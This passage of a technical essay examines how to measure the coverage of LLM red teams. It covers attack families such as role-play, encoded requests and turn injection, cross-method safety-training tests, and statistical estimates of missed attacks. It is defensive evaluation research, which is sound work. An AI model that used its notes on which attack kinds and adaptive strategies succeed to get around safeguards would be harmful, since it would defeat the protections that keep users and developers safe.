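To test this, OpenAI trained an early version of GPT‑Red against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks that succeeded on each one against the other eight. Many attacks did not transfer reliably, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. This is better evidence of useful variety than embedding distance, because the differences between attacks affected whether they worked. But OpenAI doesn't report the same test for an attacker trained against one defender,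 so it is unclear how much training against several defenders increased this variety. OpenAI also notes that people may find classes of attack that GPT‑Red misses.

### Spread and recall

A loss of spread can be a sign of low recall, because a red team can't cover kinds of attack it doesn't use. If it uses $m$ kinds, its recall is at most the combined share of the $m$ most common kinds in P. In the earlier example, role-play makes up 50% of real attacks and false claims of authority make up 30%, so recall is at most 0.50 with one kind and 0.80 with two. If P instead had 50 equally common kinds, one kind would give a recall of at most 0.02.

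There is no matching minimum for a varied red team. A measure of variety in *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) makes this easy to see. The researchers had noticed that some attackers' prompts had a high average embedding distance even though nearly all concerned the same category of harm. They therefore gave each prompt one of Llama Guard 2's 11 harm categories and set the distance between two prompts to 0 if the categories matched and 1 if they didn't. The average distance is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories.

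The same formula works for kinds of attack. Suppose red team F divides its prompts equally between role-play and false claims of authority. Its average distance is 0.5 and its recall is 0.80. Red team G divides its prompts equally among ten kinds, but real attackers use only one of them, encoded requests, which make up 5% of real attacks. G's average distance is 0.9 and its recall is 0.05.

A loss of spread is only a warning that recall may have fallen. If G stopped writing the nine unreal kinds of prompt, its distance would fall from 0.9 to 0, but its recall would stay the same. Tava's attackers may likewise have stopped writing some prompts that didn't resemble real attacks, and only a comparison with P could show whether they did.

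Prompts that are hardly attacks can still add variety. Yun and colleagues report that their method found prompts in 6 of the 11 harm categories, while the methods they compared it with tended to settle on one. Their example for the category of specialized advice is an ordinary question about how to treat tetanus. The classifier flagged the target's medical answer, so the prompt counted as a successful attack and added a category.

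A common way to get more varied text from a model is to raise its sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Verine and colleagues measured how this affected recall in programming problems, story writing and a multiplication task for which they knew P exactly. In the multiplication task, recall rose at first, then fell to zero. In programming and story writing, it improved little or not at all before falling.

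This happens because only a few tokens are acceptable at most points in a text. In the programming problems, the researchers estimate that 0.03% of the vocabulary accounts for 90% of the probability of the next token. A higher temperature moves probability to all the other tokens, and the errors accumulate. Suppose a model generates 10,000 texts of 100 tokens each. If each token has a 99% chance of being acceptable, about 3,660 texts contain no errors and are usable. If the chance falls to 95%, only about 59 are, so the sample could easily miss kinds of text that it had covered before, even though it looked more varied.

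Changing the training worked better than changing the temperature. Training with a loss designed for recall raised a one-billion-parameter model's recall on stories from 8.9% to 12.6%, while its precision stayed at about 81%. With a larger model, recall rose from 4.4% to 26.9%, but precision fell from 83% to 57%. None of these tasks involved attacks, so the results don't show how temperature would affect a particular red team, but they are a good reason not to assume that more random prompts will cover more real attacks.

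### Training on one red team's prompts and attacking with another's

Researchers can test whether training a target on red team A's prompts protects it against red team B's, instead of measuring distances between prompts. They pair A's prompts with refusals, train the target on them, and then attack it with B's prompts. They repeat the test with the teams swapped. If training on A's prompts stops B's attacks but training on B's doesn't stop A's, A has probably found weaknesses that B missed.

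Two papers each use this test to compare a new method with an older one, GFlowNet. A GFlowNet attacker learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of always pursuing the highest reward. Active Attacks adds to this by periodically training the target to refuse everything found so far and restarting the attacker, which then has to look elsewhere. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the training objective so that the attacker learns from comparisons between pairs of prompts, which makes training more stable.

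These are the attack success rates, each averaged over three runs, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the target.

| Paper | Target's safety training | Attacks from GFlowNet | Attacks from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | None | 90.66% | 77.38% |
| | GFlowNet prompts | 0.20% | 31.28% |
| | Active Attacks prompts | 0.07% | 0.81% |
| Kwon and colleagues | None | 93.75% | 92.55% |
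| | GFlowNet prompts | 4.69% | 22.53% |
| | Stable-GFlowNet prompts | 0.03% | 0.75% |

Neither new method had a higher attack success rate than GFlowNet on the original target, and Active Attacks had a clearly lower one. But both methods succeeded far more often against a target trained on GFlowNet's prompts than GFlowNet did against targets trained on theirs.

The results resemble recall if one red team's successful attacks take the place of P. If its attacks succeed at rate $s_0$ before the target is trained on the other red team's prompts and at rate $s_1$ afterwards, the training removed a share $1 - s_1/s_0$ of the successes. Training on GFlowNet's prompts removed about 60% of Active Attacks' successes, while training on Active Attacks' prompts removed 99.9% of GFlowNet's. An attack counts as covered when the target has learned to refuse it, so the target acts as the matcher and there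 is no encoder to choose.

Yun and colleagues report an advantage of about 440 times, which is 31.28% divided by 0.07%. The direction of the result is convincing, but the exact ratio means little because both rates are uncertain. If each run tested 1,024 prompts, the number used for training, then 0.07% is about two prompts out of 3,072 across the three runs. The 31.28% has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points across those runs. Averaged over four target models, the two success rates are 28.1% and 0.24%.

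Active Attacks may also have had an advantage in this test because its attackers, unlike GFlowNet's, had trained against targets with extra safety training.

In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, counts of distinct attacks agree with the cross-method test but are harder to interpret. Out of 1,024 attempts, Stable-GFlowNet produced an average of 134 clusters of successful attacks, GFlowNet about 18, and an attacker trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, only 3, although all three had similar ASRs (PPO's was 92%). But the count favors attackers with more successes, as AutoPI's technique count does. Another attacker, Jailbreak-R1, had an ASR of only 7.4% but about 75 clusters, so nearly every success was in a cluster of its own. Stable-GFlowNet had almost twice as many clusters, but from more than twelve times as many successes. The count also changes with the similarity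 threshold used to group attacks.

The cross-method test can mislead because a target can block attacks by refusing too much. A model that refused every request would make any training set look comprehensive. Yun and colleagues found that their safety training didn't harm the target's performance on six general benchmarks, but those don't test whether it still answers harmless questions that resemble the attacks. A training set that pairs an ordinary medical question with a refusal could teach the target to refuse such questions. In Tava's experiment, which checked for this problem, refusals on 56 harmless prompts rose by at most two.

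Even a well-controlled cross-method test compares red teams only with one another. Two of the other attackers in Yun and colleagues' experiment learned from existing collections of harmful prompts, but the target blocked about 99% of their attacks before any extra training. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether training on a red team's prompts helps against such attacks.

An evaluator with a log of real attacks could run the missing comparison by keeping the log out of training, training a copy of the target on the red team's prompts, and measuring how often the logged attacks work before and after. If the success rate fell from 40% to 10%, and the copy still answered harmless prompts normally, the training would have removed three quarters of the successes. The rate can also rise, as in the experiment on narrow training attacks that Damianakis and Psounis cite.

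## Estimating the share of real attacks that the red team missed

An evaluator can set a firm lower limit on recall by drawing a random sample of real attacks that arrive after the red team has finished its prompts and counting how many the prompts match. This limit holds only under several assumptions, and most attack logs violate at least one of them. Methods from statistics and software testing estimate how much a sample has missed, but they don't measure recall when applied to a red team's own prompts.

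### Testing recall on later attacks

If the red team's recall is $r$ and the evaluator draws $n$ real attacks independently, the prompts match all $n$ with probability $r^n$. When all $n$ match, the 95% lower limit on recall is the value of $r$ that makes this probability 5%, which is $0.05^{1/n}$. For 300 attacks, the limit is 0.99.

If only 270 match, the estimate is 0.90. The exact 95% interval runs from $r_L$ to $r_U$, where

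$$\sum_{i=270}^{300}\binom{300}{i} r_L^{\,i}(1-r_L)^{300-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{270}\binom{300}{i} r_U^{\,i}(1-r_U)^{300-i} = 0.025.$$

This gives 0.860 to 0.932. Narrowing the interval to about one percentage point on either side would take roughly 3,500 attacks.

The red team must finish before it sees the test attacks. Otherwise it can imitate them, and a match is no evidence about attacks it hasn't seen. The evaluator should also choose the matcher beforehand.

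Even a perfect recall score on a sample of attacks doesn't rule out rare misses. If a service receives a million attacks a year, a recall of 0.99 means that 10,000 have no counterpart among the prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a clean result, one with no failures, provides when failures are rare. The paper deals with harmful replies to test prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to unmatched attacks. Suppose the red team misses either 1% or 0.5% of real attacks. A clean result on 300 attacks is 4.5 times as likely at the lower rate, and reaching a ratio of ten to one takes a clean result on 458 attacks. A single miss in 300 would still favor the lower rate, by 2.3 to 1.

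If the red team missed either 0.1% or 0.05% of real attacks, a test of 300 attacks that finds no misses favors the lower rate by only 1.16 to 1. Favoring it by ten to one would take about 4,600 attacks with no misses. A test of a few hundred attacks can therefore rule out common gaps, but it provides almost no evidence about families that make up one real attack in a thousand.

### Errors by the matcher

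Suppose true recall is 0.60 and the matcher wrongly counts as found a quarter of the attacks that the red team missed. Measured recall is then 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

If the matcher accepts a share $s$ of the attacks that the red team really covered and a share $f$ of those it missed, the measured recall $m$ and the true recall $r$ are related by

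$$m = s\,r + f\,(1-r), \qquad r = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

With $s = 1$, $f = 0.25$ and $m = 0.70$, the corrected recall is 0.60. But evaluators have to estimate $f$, and if it could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35, true recall could be anywhere from 0.65 down to 0.54. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

A matcher can seem very accurate on pairs of prompts and still have a high $f$. Suppose it wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a thousand. The evaluator compares each real attack with every red-team prompt, and one false match is enough to count the attack as covered. With 1,000 prompts and independent errors, the matcher would accept a missed attack with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. A red team could therefore raise its measured recall just by writing more prompts.

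To estimate $f$ directly, the evaluator can remove every prompt of one family from the red team's set and count the real attacks of that family that the matcher still accepts, all of which are false matches. People should also check a sample of the rejected attacks for matches the matcher missed.

The same error matters less when recall is very high, because it affects only the missed attacks. If all 300 attacks match, the lower limit on recall falls from 0.99 to 0.987 when $f$ is 0.25, and to 0.973 when $f$ is 0.63.

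### Unrecorded and copied attacks

A random sample from a log represents only the attacks in the log. As with attacks that a detector misses, the unrecorded ones leave a range for overall recall. If a share $u$ of real attacks never enters the log and the red team's recall on the rest is $r$, then

$$(1-u)\,r \;\le\; \text{overall recall} \;\le\; (1-u)\,r + u.$$

If 30% of attacks go unrecorded and recall on the rest is 0.95, overall recall lies between 0.665 and 0.965. Testing more recorded attacks can't narrow this range, but an elusion sample of unflagged conversations might. Overall recall is often more likely to be in the lower part of the range, because detectors and red teams are both likely to miss unfamiliar techniques.

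Software testers have a similar problem. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, points out that a statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of flaw the testing tools can detect. An input may trigger a serious vulnerability that no tool detects.

Attacks can also go unrecorded because the people who find them have nowhere useful to report them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an opinion piece, calls on developers to give outside researchers effective reporting channels. A co-author had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, in two of four leading models. The jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public. These findings are a reason to doubt that $u$ is close to zero, but they don't give its value.

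Copied attacks cause a different error. Suppose the 300 test attacks come from 30 campaigns, each of which sent ten copies of one prompt. The red team either matches all ten copies or none, so the evaluator really has 30 independent results. If all of them match, the lower limit is $0.05^{1/30}$, or 0.905 instead of 0.99. When attacks within a campaign are similar but not identical, the effective sample size is approximately

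$$\frac{n}{1 + (c-1)\rho},$$

where $c$ is the number of attacks per campaign and $\rho$ is the correlation between matches within a campaign. With ten attacks per campaign and a correlation of 0.5, 300 attacks are worth about 55.

Whether copies matter depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To estimate recall on all the attacks in last year's log, a random sample of 300 attacks is enough, copies included. But if the evaluator uses one week's log to predict the coming year, a large campaign in that week counts as only one event, however many copies it includes. The evaluator should then sample from many weeks and calculate the uncertainty by campaign. Even a long log can't account for later changes in attackers' tactics.

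### The Good–Turing estimate

Sometimes the red team models its prompts on the whole log, which leaves no attacks for a test. If it reproduced every kind of attack in the log, its recall on the log is necessarily 1. Its recall on new attacks is at least $1 - M$, where $M$ is the missing mass, the probability that the next real attack is of a kind not yet in the log.

The standard estimate comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on it while breaking German Enigma ciphers. If $f_1$ kinds appear exactly once in a sample of $N$ draws, then

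$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{N}.$$

We can see why this works by removing one attack from the log and treating it as the next to arrive. Its kind is new to the remaining log only if it appeared exactly once in the original. Repeating this for every attack shows that the share whose kind would be new is $f_1/N$. For example, if 60 kinds appear once each in a log of 1,000 attacks, about 6% of new attacks will be of unseen kinds, and a red team that covers the whole log has an estimated recall of at least 0.94.

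An evaluator also doesn't need a list of the kinds of attack to calculate the estimate this way. They can run the matcher on the log and count the attacks that match no other attack in it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same idea to predict errors in language models. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. Their proof uses an error bound that follows from work by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least $1-\gamma$,

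$$|M - \hat M| \le \frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

The bound holds for any distribution, even the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) proved in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* that in large samples the worst-case average squared error of Good–Turing is between $0.608/N$ and $0.618/N$. The last column below is $\sqrt{0.618/N}$.

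| Attacks in the log | 95% error bound | Typical error in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.161 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.008 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

With 60 singletons (kinds seen once) in 1,000 attacks, the bound guarantees only that the missing mass is below about 0.22. Rajaraman and colleagues also approximate the error using the number of kinds seen twice. If there are 20 of those, the typical error is about 0.01, so 0.04 to 0.08 is a reasonable estimate of the missing mass, but not a guaranteed range. They also proved that no estimator can have a worst-case squared error below about $0.25/N$, so beyond that point only a larger log can reduce the worst-case error.

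The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of attack. If every different wording is a separate kind, almost every attack in the log may be a singleton, and the missing mass will be close to 1. With six broad classes, there may be no singletons. Iyer and colleagues describe their categories as design choices, and the attacks they collected form 2,521 groups by name but fill only 401 of their types. Evaluators should therefore use the same matcher for the missing mass as for recall. The earlier problems with unrecorded and copied attacks also apply here. Ten copies of a new attack are especially misleading because they make a singleton look like a well-established kind.

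### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers already use Good–Turing to decide when to stop fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to sampling insects in a rainforest, where each input is an insect and the behavior it triggers is its species. The share of inputs that triggered a behavior seen only once estimates the chance that the next input will trigger a new behavior.

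Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images, and counted the different paths that inputs took through the code.

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

AFL had found no crashes, so any crash would count as a new behavior. The chance that the next input would cause one was therefore no higher than the figures in the last column. A tester could use this limit to decide whether another day of fuzzing was worthwhile.

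Böhme notes that these claims hold only for the inputs AFL can generate. They also assume that the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which isn't true of AFL. When an input reaches a new path, AFL keeps it and makes variations on it, so it becomes more likely to reach nearby behavior. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that standard estimators can substantially underestimate the remaining risk, and proposed new estimators to deal with the bias.

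Most automated red teams are adaptive in the same way. *CART* (2026) describes one that uses each test to help choose the next. It found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts did, on every target where the researchers could compare the two. But they caution that their results describe what the search found, not how often a deployed model would fail.

Adaptation can distort the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a red team writes 100 varied prompts, and 30 of them are the only examples of their kind. It then writes 900 variations on a common attack that worked. The estimated missing mass is now 30/1,000, or 0.03. But if the red team went back to writing varied prompts, the chance that the next one would be of a new kind would be about 30/100, or 0.30. The estimate fell because the red team stopped exploring, even though the 900 variations revealed no new kinds of attack.

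The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high when one input belongs to several kinds. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example of 190 program runs in which 1,533 pieces of code were each reached by only one run. Good–Turing gives 1,533/190 = 8.07, which can't be a probability. Only three runs reached any of these pieces, so the chance that the next run will find something new is about 3/190, or 0.02. Lee and Böhme use this second calculation, which comes from a method by Ma and Chao. On real software, its median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's.

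The correction matters for prompt injections, which often combine several techniques. Suppose 40 techniques each appear once in a log of 1,000 attacks, but all 40 are found in just 15 of those attacks. The chance that the next attack contains a new technique is then about 0.015, not 0.04. For an adaptive red team whose prompts combine techniques, the two errors have opposite signs, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

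### Whose attacks the estimate describes

Even if all these statistical problems were fixed, an estimate from the red team's own prompts still wouldn't measure recall. Suppose red team H writes 10,000 independent prompts of five kinds, with at least 1,000 of each. There are no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 0, with a 95% upper bound of 0.051. But if real attackers use those five kinds in only 40% of their attacks, H's recall is 0.40.

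If H writes another 90,000 prompts of the same five kinds, the bound falls to 0.016 but H's recall stays at 0.40. The missing mass here is that of Q, which is the chance that H's next prompt would be of a kind H hasn't written before. A low value is good evidence that running H for longer won't help much, but it isn't evidence about P. To learn about P, the evaluator has to count singletons in a sample of real attacks.

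*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2018) describes the same difficulty in running power grids. Operators need to find the rare combinations of faults that could cause a blackout, but they only have time to simulate some of the possible combinations. They can build a generator that proposes dangerous combinations, but it will usually concentrate on a few and neglect the rest. Which ones it favors depends on engineering choices that are sometimes arbitrary.

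Bubeck and colleagues therefore use several generators. For each one, their algorithm counts the dangerous cases that it has found exactly once and no other generator has found, and divides that count by the generator's number of draws. It then adds an allowance for uncertainty and draws next from the generator with the highest total. A developer could divide a testing budget among several red teams in this way, counting only attacks that cause serious harm. The method is designed for generators with fixed distributions, which adaptive red teams don't have. Its guarantee also assumes that no two generators can find the same dangerous case, although the algorithm did well in experiments where this wasn't true. The method can't help with attacks that none of the generators would produce.

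### Comparing two red teams

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two samples. To estimate a fish population, biologists mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked. Geer (2015) traces the method's use on software to a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta, who considered using parallel reviews of a design to estimate how many flaws every reviewer had missed.

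Suppose one red team finds $n_1$ kinds of attack, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ kinds are on both lists. If the teams work independently and every kind is equally easy to find, the share of the second team's kinds that the first team also found, $m/n_2$, estimates the share of all kinds that the first team found. The estimated total is therefore

$$\hat K = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If the teams find 60 and 50 kinds of attack, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they found 80, so they missed about 20. Small overlaps make the estimate unstable. With lists of 20 and 15 and an overlap of 3, the estimate is also 100, but one more shared kind would lower it to 75 and one fewer would raise it to 150.

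Some kinds of attack are usually harder for red teams to find than others. Suppose there are 200 kinds, and each of two teams has a 90% chance of finding each of 50 easy kinds and a 10% chance of finding each of 150 hard ones. On average, each team finds 45 easy kinds and 15 hard ones, for a total of 60. Both teams find about 42 of the same kinds, almost all of them easy, so the estimated total is 60 × 60/42, or about 86. Together the teams have found 78 kinds, so about eight appear to remain, but the actual number is 122.

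This happens even when the two teams never communicate, as long as they share habits, such as using attacker models trained on the same published jailbreaks. Kinds of attack that neither team could find never affect the estimate. The estimate can also be too high, for example if the second team deliberately avoids what the first one found, or if the matcher fails to recognize two attacks as the same. In the first example, a matcher that missed 10 of the 30 shared kinds would raise the estimate from 100 to 150.

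Two runs of the same system are an especially poor choice. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports on language models that each searched a program's code for vulnerabilities twice. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities found in both runs, divided by the number found in at least one, ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. If a model's two runs found equal numbers, the capture–recapture estimate would be that together they had found 77% of all the vulnerabilities at the low end of this range and 99% at the high end. But the 99% may only mean that the model is consistent. It would probably overlook the same vulnerabilities every time, and a different model or a human might find them.

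The method is more useful when one of the two lists is a sample of real attacks. The share $m/n_2$ is then the red team's recall against that sample, with every kind of attack counted equally. This doesn't require the red team to find every kind equally easily, but the sample still has to represent the attacks the evaluator cares about.

### The number of unseen kinds

A developer might want to know how many kinds of attack remain, not just how often attackers use them. This is much harder to estimate. In *STADS*, Böhme estimated the total number of paths from the paths that AFL had reached once or twice, using a formula developed by the statistician Anne Chao. If $S$ is the number of kinds seen so far and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice, the estimate is approximately

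$$\hat K = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, including 447 seen once and 70 seen twice. The formula gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The earlier estimate was about 18% higher than the later one.

On other programs, the estimates have been too low. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, tested seven estimators and found that fuzzers could keep reaching new code after passing the predicted maximum. In week-long runs on 32 programs, code coverage showed any sign of leveling off on only one when they plotted time on a logarithmic scale. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test whether the estimates become reliable when the number of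 kinds seen once equals the number seen twice. They will compare adaptive fuzzers with purely random ones and use artificial programs whose true totals they know.

The total number of kinds is hard to estimate because very rare kinds take up very little probability. Suppose 6% of real attacks belong to rare kinds. There could be 6,000 of these kinds, each making up one attack in 100,000, or 60,000 kinds, each making up one in a million. Either way, a log of 1,000 attacks would probably contain about 60 of them, once each. The Good–Turing estimate would be correct in both cases, but we could not tell from the log which total was right. Liyanage and colleagues explain that Chao considered a single estimate of the total unreasonable for this reason and proposed a lower bound instead.

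Estimating the total therefore requires an assumption about the rarest kind. Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant proved in 2011 that if every kind has a probability of at least $1/k$, estimating the number of kinds to within a small fraction of $k$ takes a sample on the order of $k/\log k$. Yihong Wu and Pengkun Yang later showed how the requirement depends on accuracy. For an error of at most $\varepsilon k$, the best possible estimator needs on the order of

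$$\frac{k}{\log k}\,\log^2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

draws. Simply counting the kinds that appear takes on the order of $k\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so even the best method saves only a logarithmic factor. If the rarest kind makes up one attack in a million instead of one in a thousand, the required sample is about 500 times as large. For most developers, the missing mass is the more practical figure to report.

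### Use on language-model attacks

No published study appears to apply Good–Turing or capture–recapture to attacks on language models. The closest work is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which estimates how likely each query is to draw a particular harmful response if someone sends it repeatedly. The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities change predictably as the number of queries grows, so they could use a small test to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger set. Such a forecast could warn a developer that a rare failure will become likely at scale, but it doesn't estimate how many real attacks use techniques that a red team never tried.

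The public attacks from LLMail-Inject could provide a first test of Good–Turing. A researcher could divide the teams at random, estimate the missing mass from one half, and check how many attacks by the other half are of new kinds. Teams adapted their attacks to feedback, and some submitted far more than others, so the researcher should draw one attack from each team and repeat the calculation many times with new draws. With 839 participants, each draw would be small, and the guaranteed bound on the error would be at least 0.17. But the repeated comparisons would show whether the estimate was usually close.

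## From a recall score to a claim about safety

Recall doesn't depend on the target. To estimate how often the target will misbehave in use, a developer therefore has to combine recall with the test results and an assumption about what attackers will do next.

### From a clean test to real attacks

Suppose the red team from the five-family example learns to hide instructions in documents. It now misses only encoded requests, which make up 5% of real attacks, so its support recall is 0.95. Its prompts are 60% role-play, 25% false claims of authority, 5% hidden instructions and 10% gibberish. The developer runs 10,000 of these prompts against the target, and none succeeds. If the prompts are independent draws from Q, the 95% upper limit on the target's failure rate on Q is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

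That result alone puts no limit on the failure rate for real attacks. As Kaur points out, the target might fail only on inputs that are very rare in Q and very common in P. The precision-recall curve can supply the missing link if real attacks in each family succeed no more often than the red team's prompts in that family. For any $\lambda$,

$$\text{failure rate on } P \;\le\; \frac{\text{failure rate on } Q}{\lambda} + 1 - \beta(\lambda).$$

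This follows from splitting each family's share of P into the part up to $Q(x)/\lambda$ and any excess. The first parts together add at most $1/\lambda$ times the failure rate on Q to the failure rate on P. The excesses sum to $1-\beta(\lambda)$, the shortfall in recall, and in the worst case the target fails on all of them.

In the example, $\lambda = 1/3$ gives a recall of 0.95, so the limit is 3 × 0.03% + 5%, or 5.09%. Another million clean tests would reduce the first term to nearly zero, but the limit would still be just above 5%.

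The condition on success rates is hard to meet. If the attacker model writes clumsy role-play prompts and people write subtle ones, the model's prompts could fail against the target while people's prompts succeed, and the formula would no longer hold.

Kaur also compared two jailbreak benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most of those queries are ordinary use, so the gap doesn't show that the benchmarks are far from real attacks. Kaur argues that building a large public collection of real attack traffic should take priority over enlarging the benchmarks.

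### Attackers move to what works

The 5% limit also assumes that P stays as the evaluator measured it. Suppose the target refuses everything in the three covered families but complies with 80% of encoded requests. Its failure rate on real attacks is then 0.05 × 0.80, or 4%. If attackers then learn that encoding works and encoded requests rise to 60% of attacks, recall falls from 0.95 to 0.40 and the failure rate rises to 48%, although neither the prompts nor the target has changed.

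There is good evidence that attackers who adapt to a defense succeed much more often than fixed prompts do. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defenses against jailbreaks and injections. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defenses, but exceeded 90% for most of them once attackers adapted to each one.

Recall is an average over P, so a weakness in a rare family hardly affects it. An attacker who can choose freely cares only about the weakest family. Damianakis and Psounis express this with a survival rate $R_c$, the share of scenarios in which the target holds out against the best attacker restricted to class $c$. If $C$ is the set of all classes and $S$ the set that the evaluation tested, then

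$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c.$$

Suppose a target has survival rates of 95%, 90% and 85% on three tested classes and 20% on an untested one. Its worst case would appear to be 85%. The evaluation overstates worst-case robustness unless it happens to include the weakest class.

Damianakis and Psounis illustrate the size of the gap with figures they attribute to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, it survived in 36% of the same scenarios.

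The general attacker may have done worse because it spread its attempts over many techniques, while the restricted attacker used all of its attempts on one that worked. A general attacker can normally use turn injection too, so lack of access to that technique may not explain the gap. Either way, a developer who ran only the general search would have overestimated the model's worst-case survival by at least 24 percentage points. Worst-case survival could be lower than 36%, because another technique or a better attacker might succeed more often. This result covers one model and one technique, so the gap may be a different size on other targets.

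Worst-case survival can also be too pessimistic. Damianakis and Psounis note that attackers outside the laboratory rarely know the details of the system they attack, and that each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to catch them. An average over P is reasonable for common, minor harms, where the developer wants to know how many incidents to expect. The weakest family matters more when one success would be a disaster.

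### Testing each family hard enough

A family counts toward support recall even if the red team wrote only a few prompts in it. In the example, the 10,000 clean tests include about 6,000 role-play prompts and 500 hidden instructions. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 0.05% for role-play and 0.6% for hidden instructions. The tests provide no upper limit for encoded requests.

Kaur's evidential ceiling describes how much such results can prove. It is the largest factor by which a single result could change the odds that a target is unsafe, given a fixed testing budget. As in the comparison of miss rates, divide the probability of a clean result at one failure rate, $p$, by its probability at a lower, acceptable rate, $rp$. For $n$ tests, the ratio is

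$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n \approx e^{-np(1-r)}.$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the target is unsafe by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after the test. The smallest possible ratio comes from using the whole budget, $N$ tests, so the ceiling for a clean result is about $Np(1-r)/\ln 2$ bits, where each bit halves the odds. A clean result can therefore halve the odds only if

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 2}{N(1-r)}.$$

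With a budget of 100,000 independent tests and $r = 0.5$, this boundary is about 1.4 failures in 100,000. For rarer failures, even a perfect result wouldn't halve the odds that the target is unsafe. Setting $r$ to 0, so that the alternative is a target that never fails, only lowers the boundary to about 0.7 in 100,000.

A target with a failure rate of one in a million has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. A target that never fails would always pass, so a clean result hardly distinguishes the two. But if attackers made ten million attempts a year, the first target would fail about ten times.

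Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight evaluation suites. For each failure rate, the table gives the probability that a target with that rate would pass with no failures. It includes AdvBench, the largest suite in the audit (a subset of SafetyBench), and a hypothetical suite at the limit of the budget.

| True failure rate | AdvBench (520 prompts) | SafetyBench subset (2,100) | 100,000 prompts | Prompts needed to reduce the probability to 5% |
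|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1% or higher, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 0.1% or higher. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the suites would have only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. A reliable comparison would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

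These are calculations from the number of prompts and assumed failure rates, not results from running the suites. Two of the suites aren't designed to make a model produce harmful text. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The audit can help judge what a suite of a given size can prove, but it doesn't rank the suites by quality.

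Kaur's paper argues that when failures are common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, but both results can favor the safer target. With 520 prompts and possible failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 3.8 bits of evidence and a single failure carries 2.8. The single failure still favors the safer target here, as a single missed attack does in a sample of 300. The two results favor different targets, with the clean result stronger, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

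### Counting adaptive campaigns

If an adaptive attacker writes 100 prompts, basing each on the target's last reply, the prompts aren't independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Another trial requires a new random seed or a new operator, with nothing carried over. Treating the 100 prompts as separate trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

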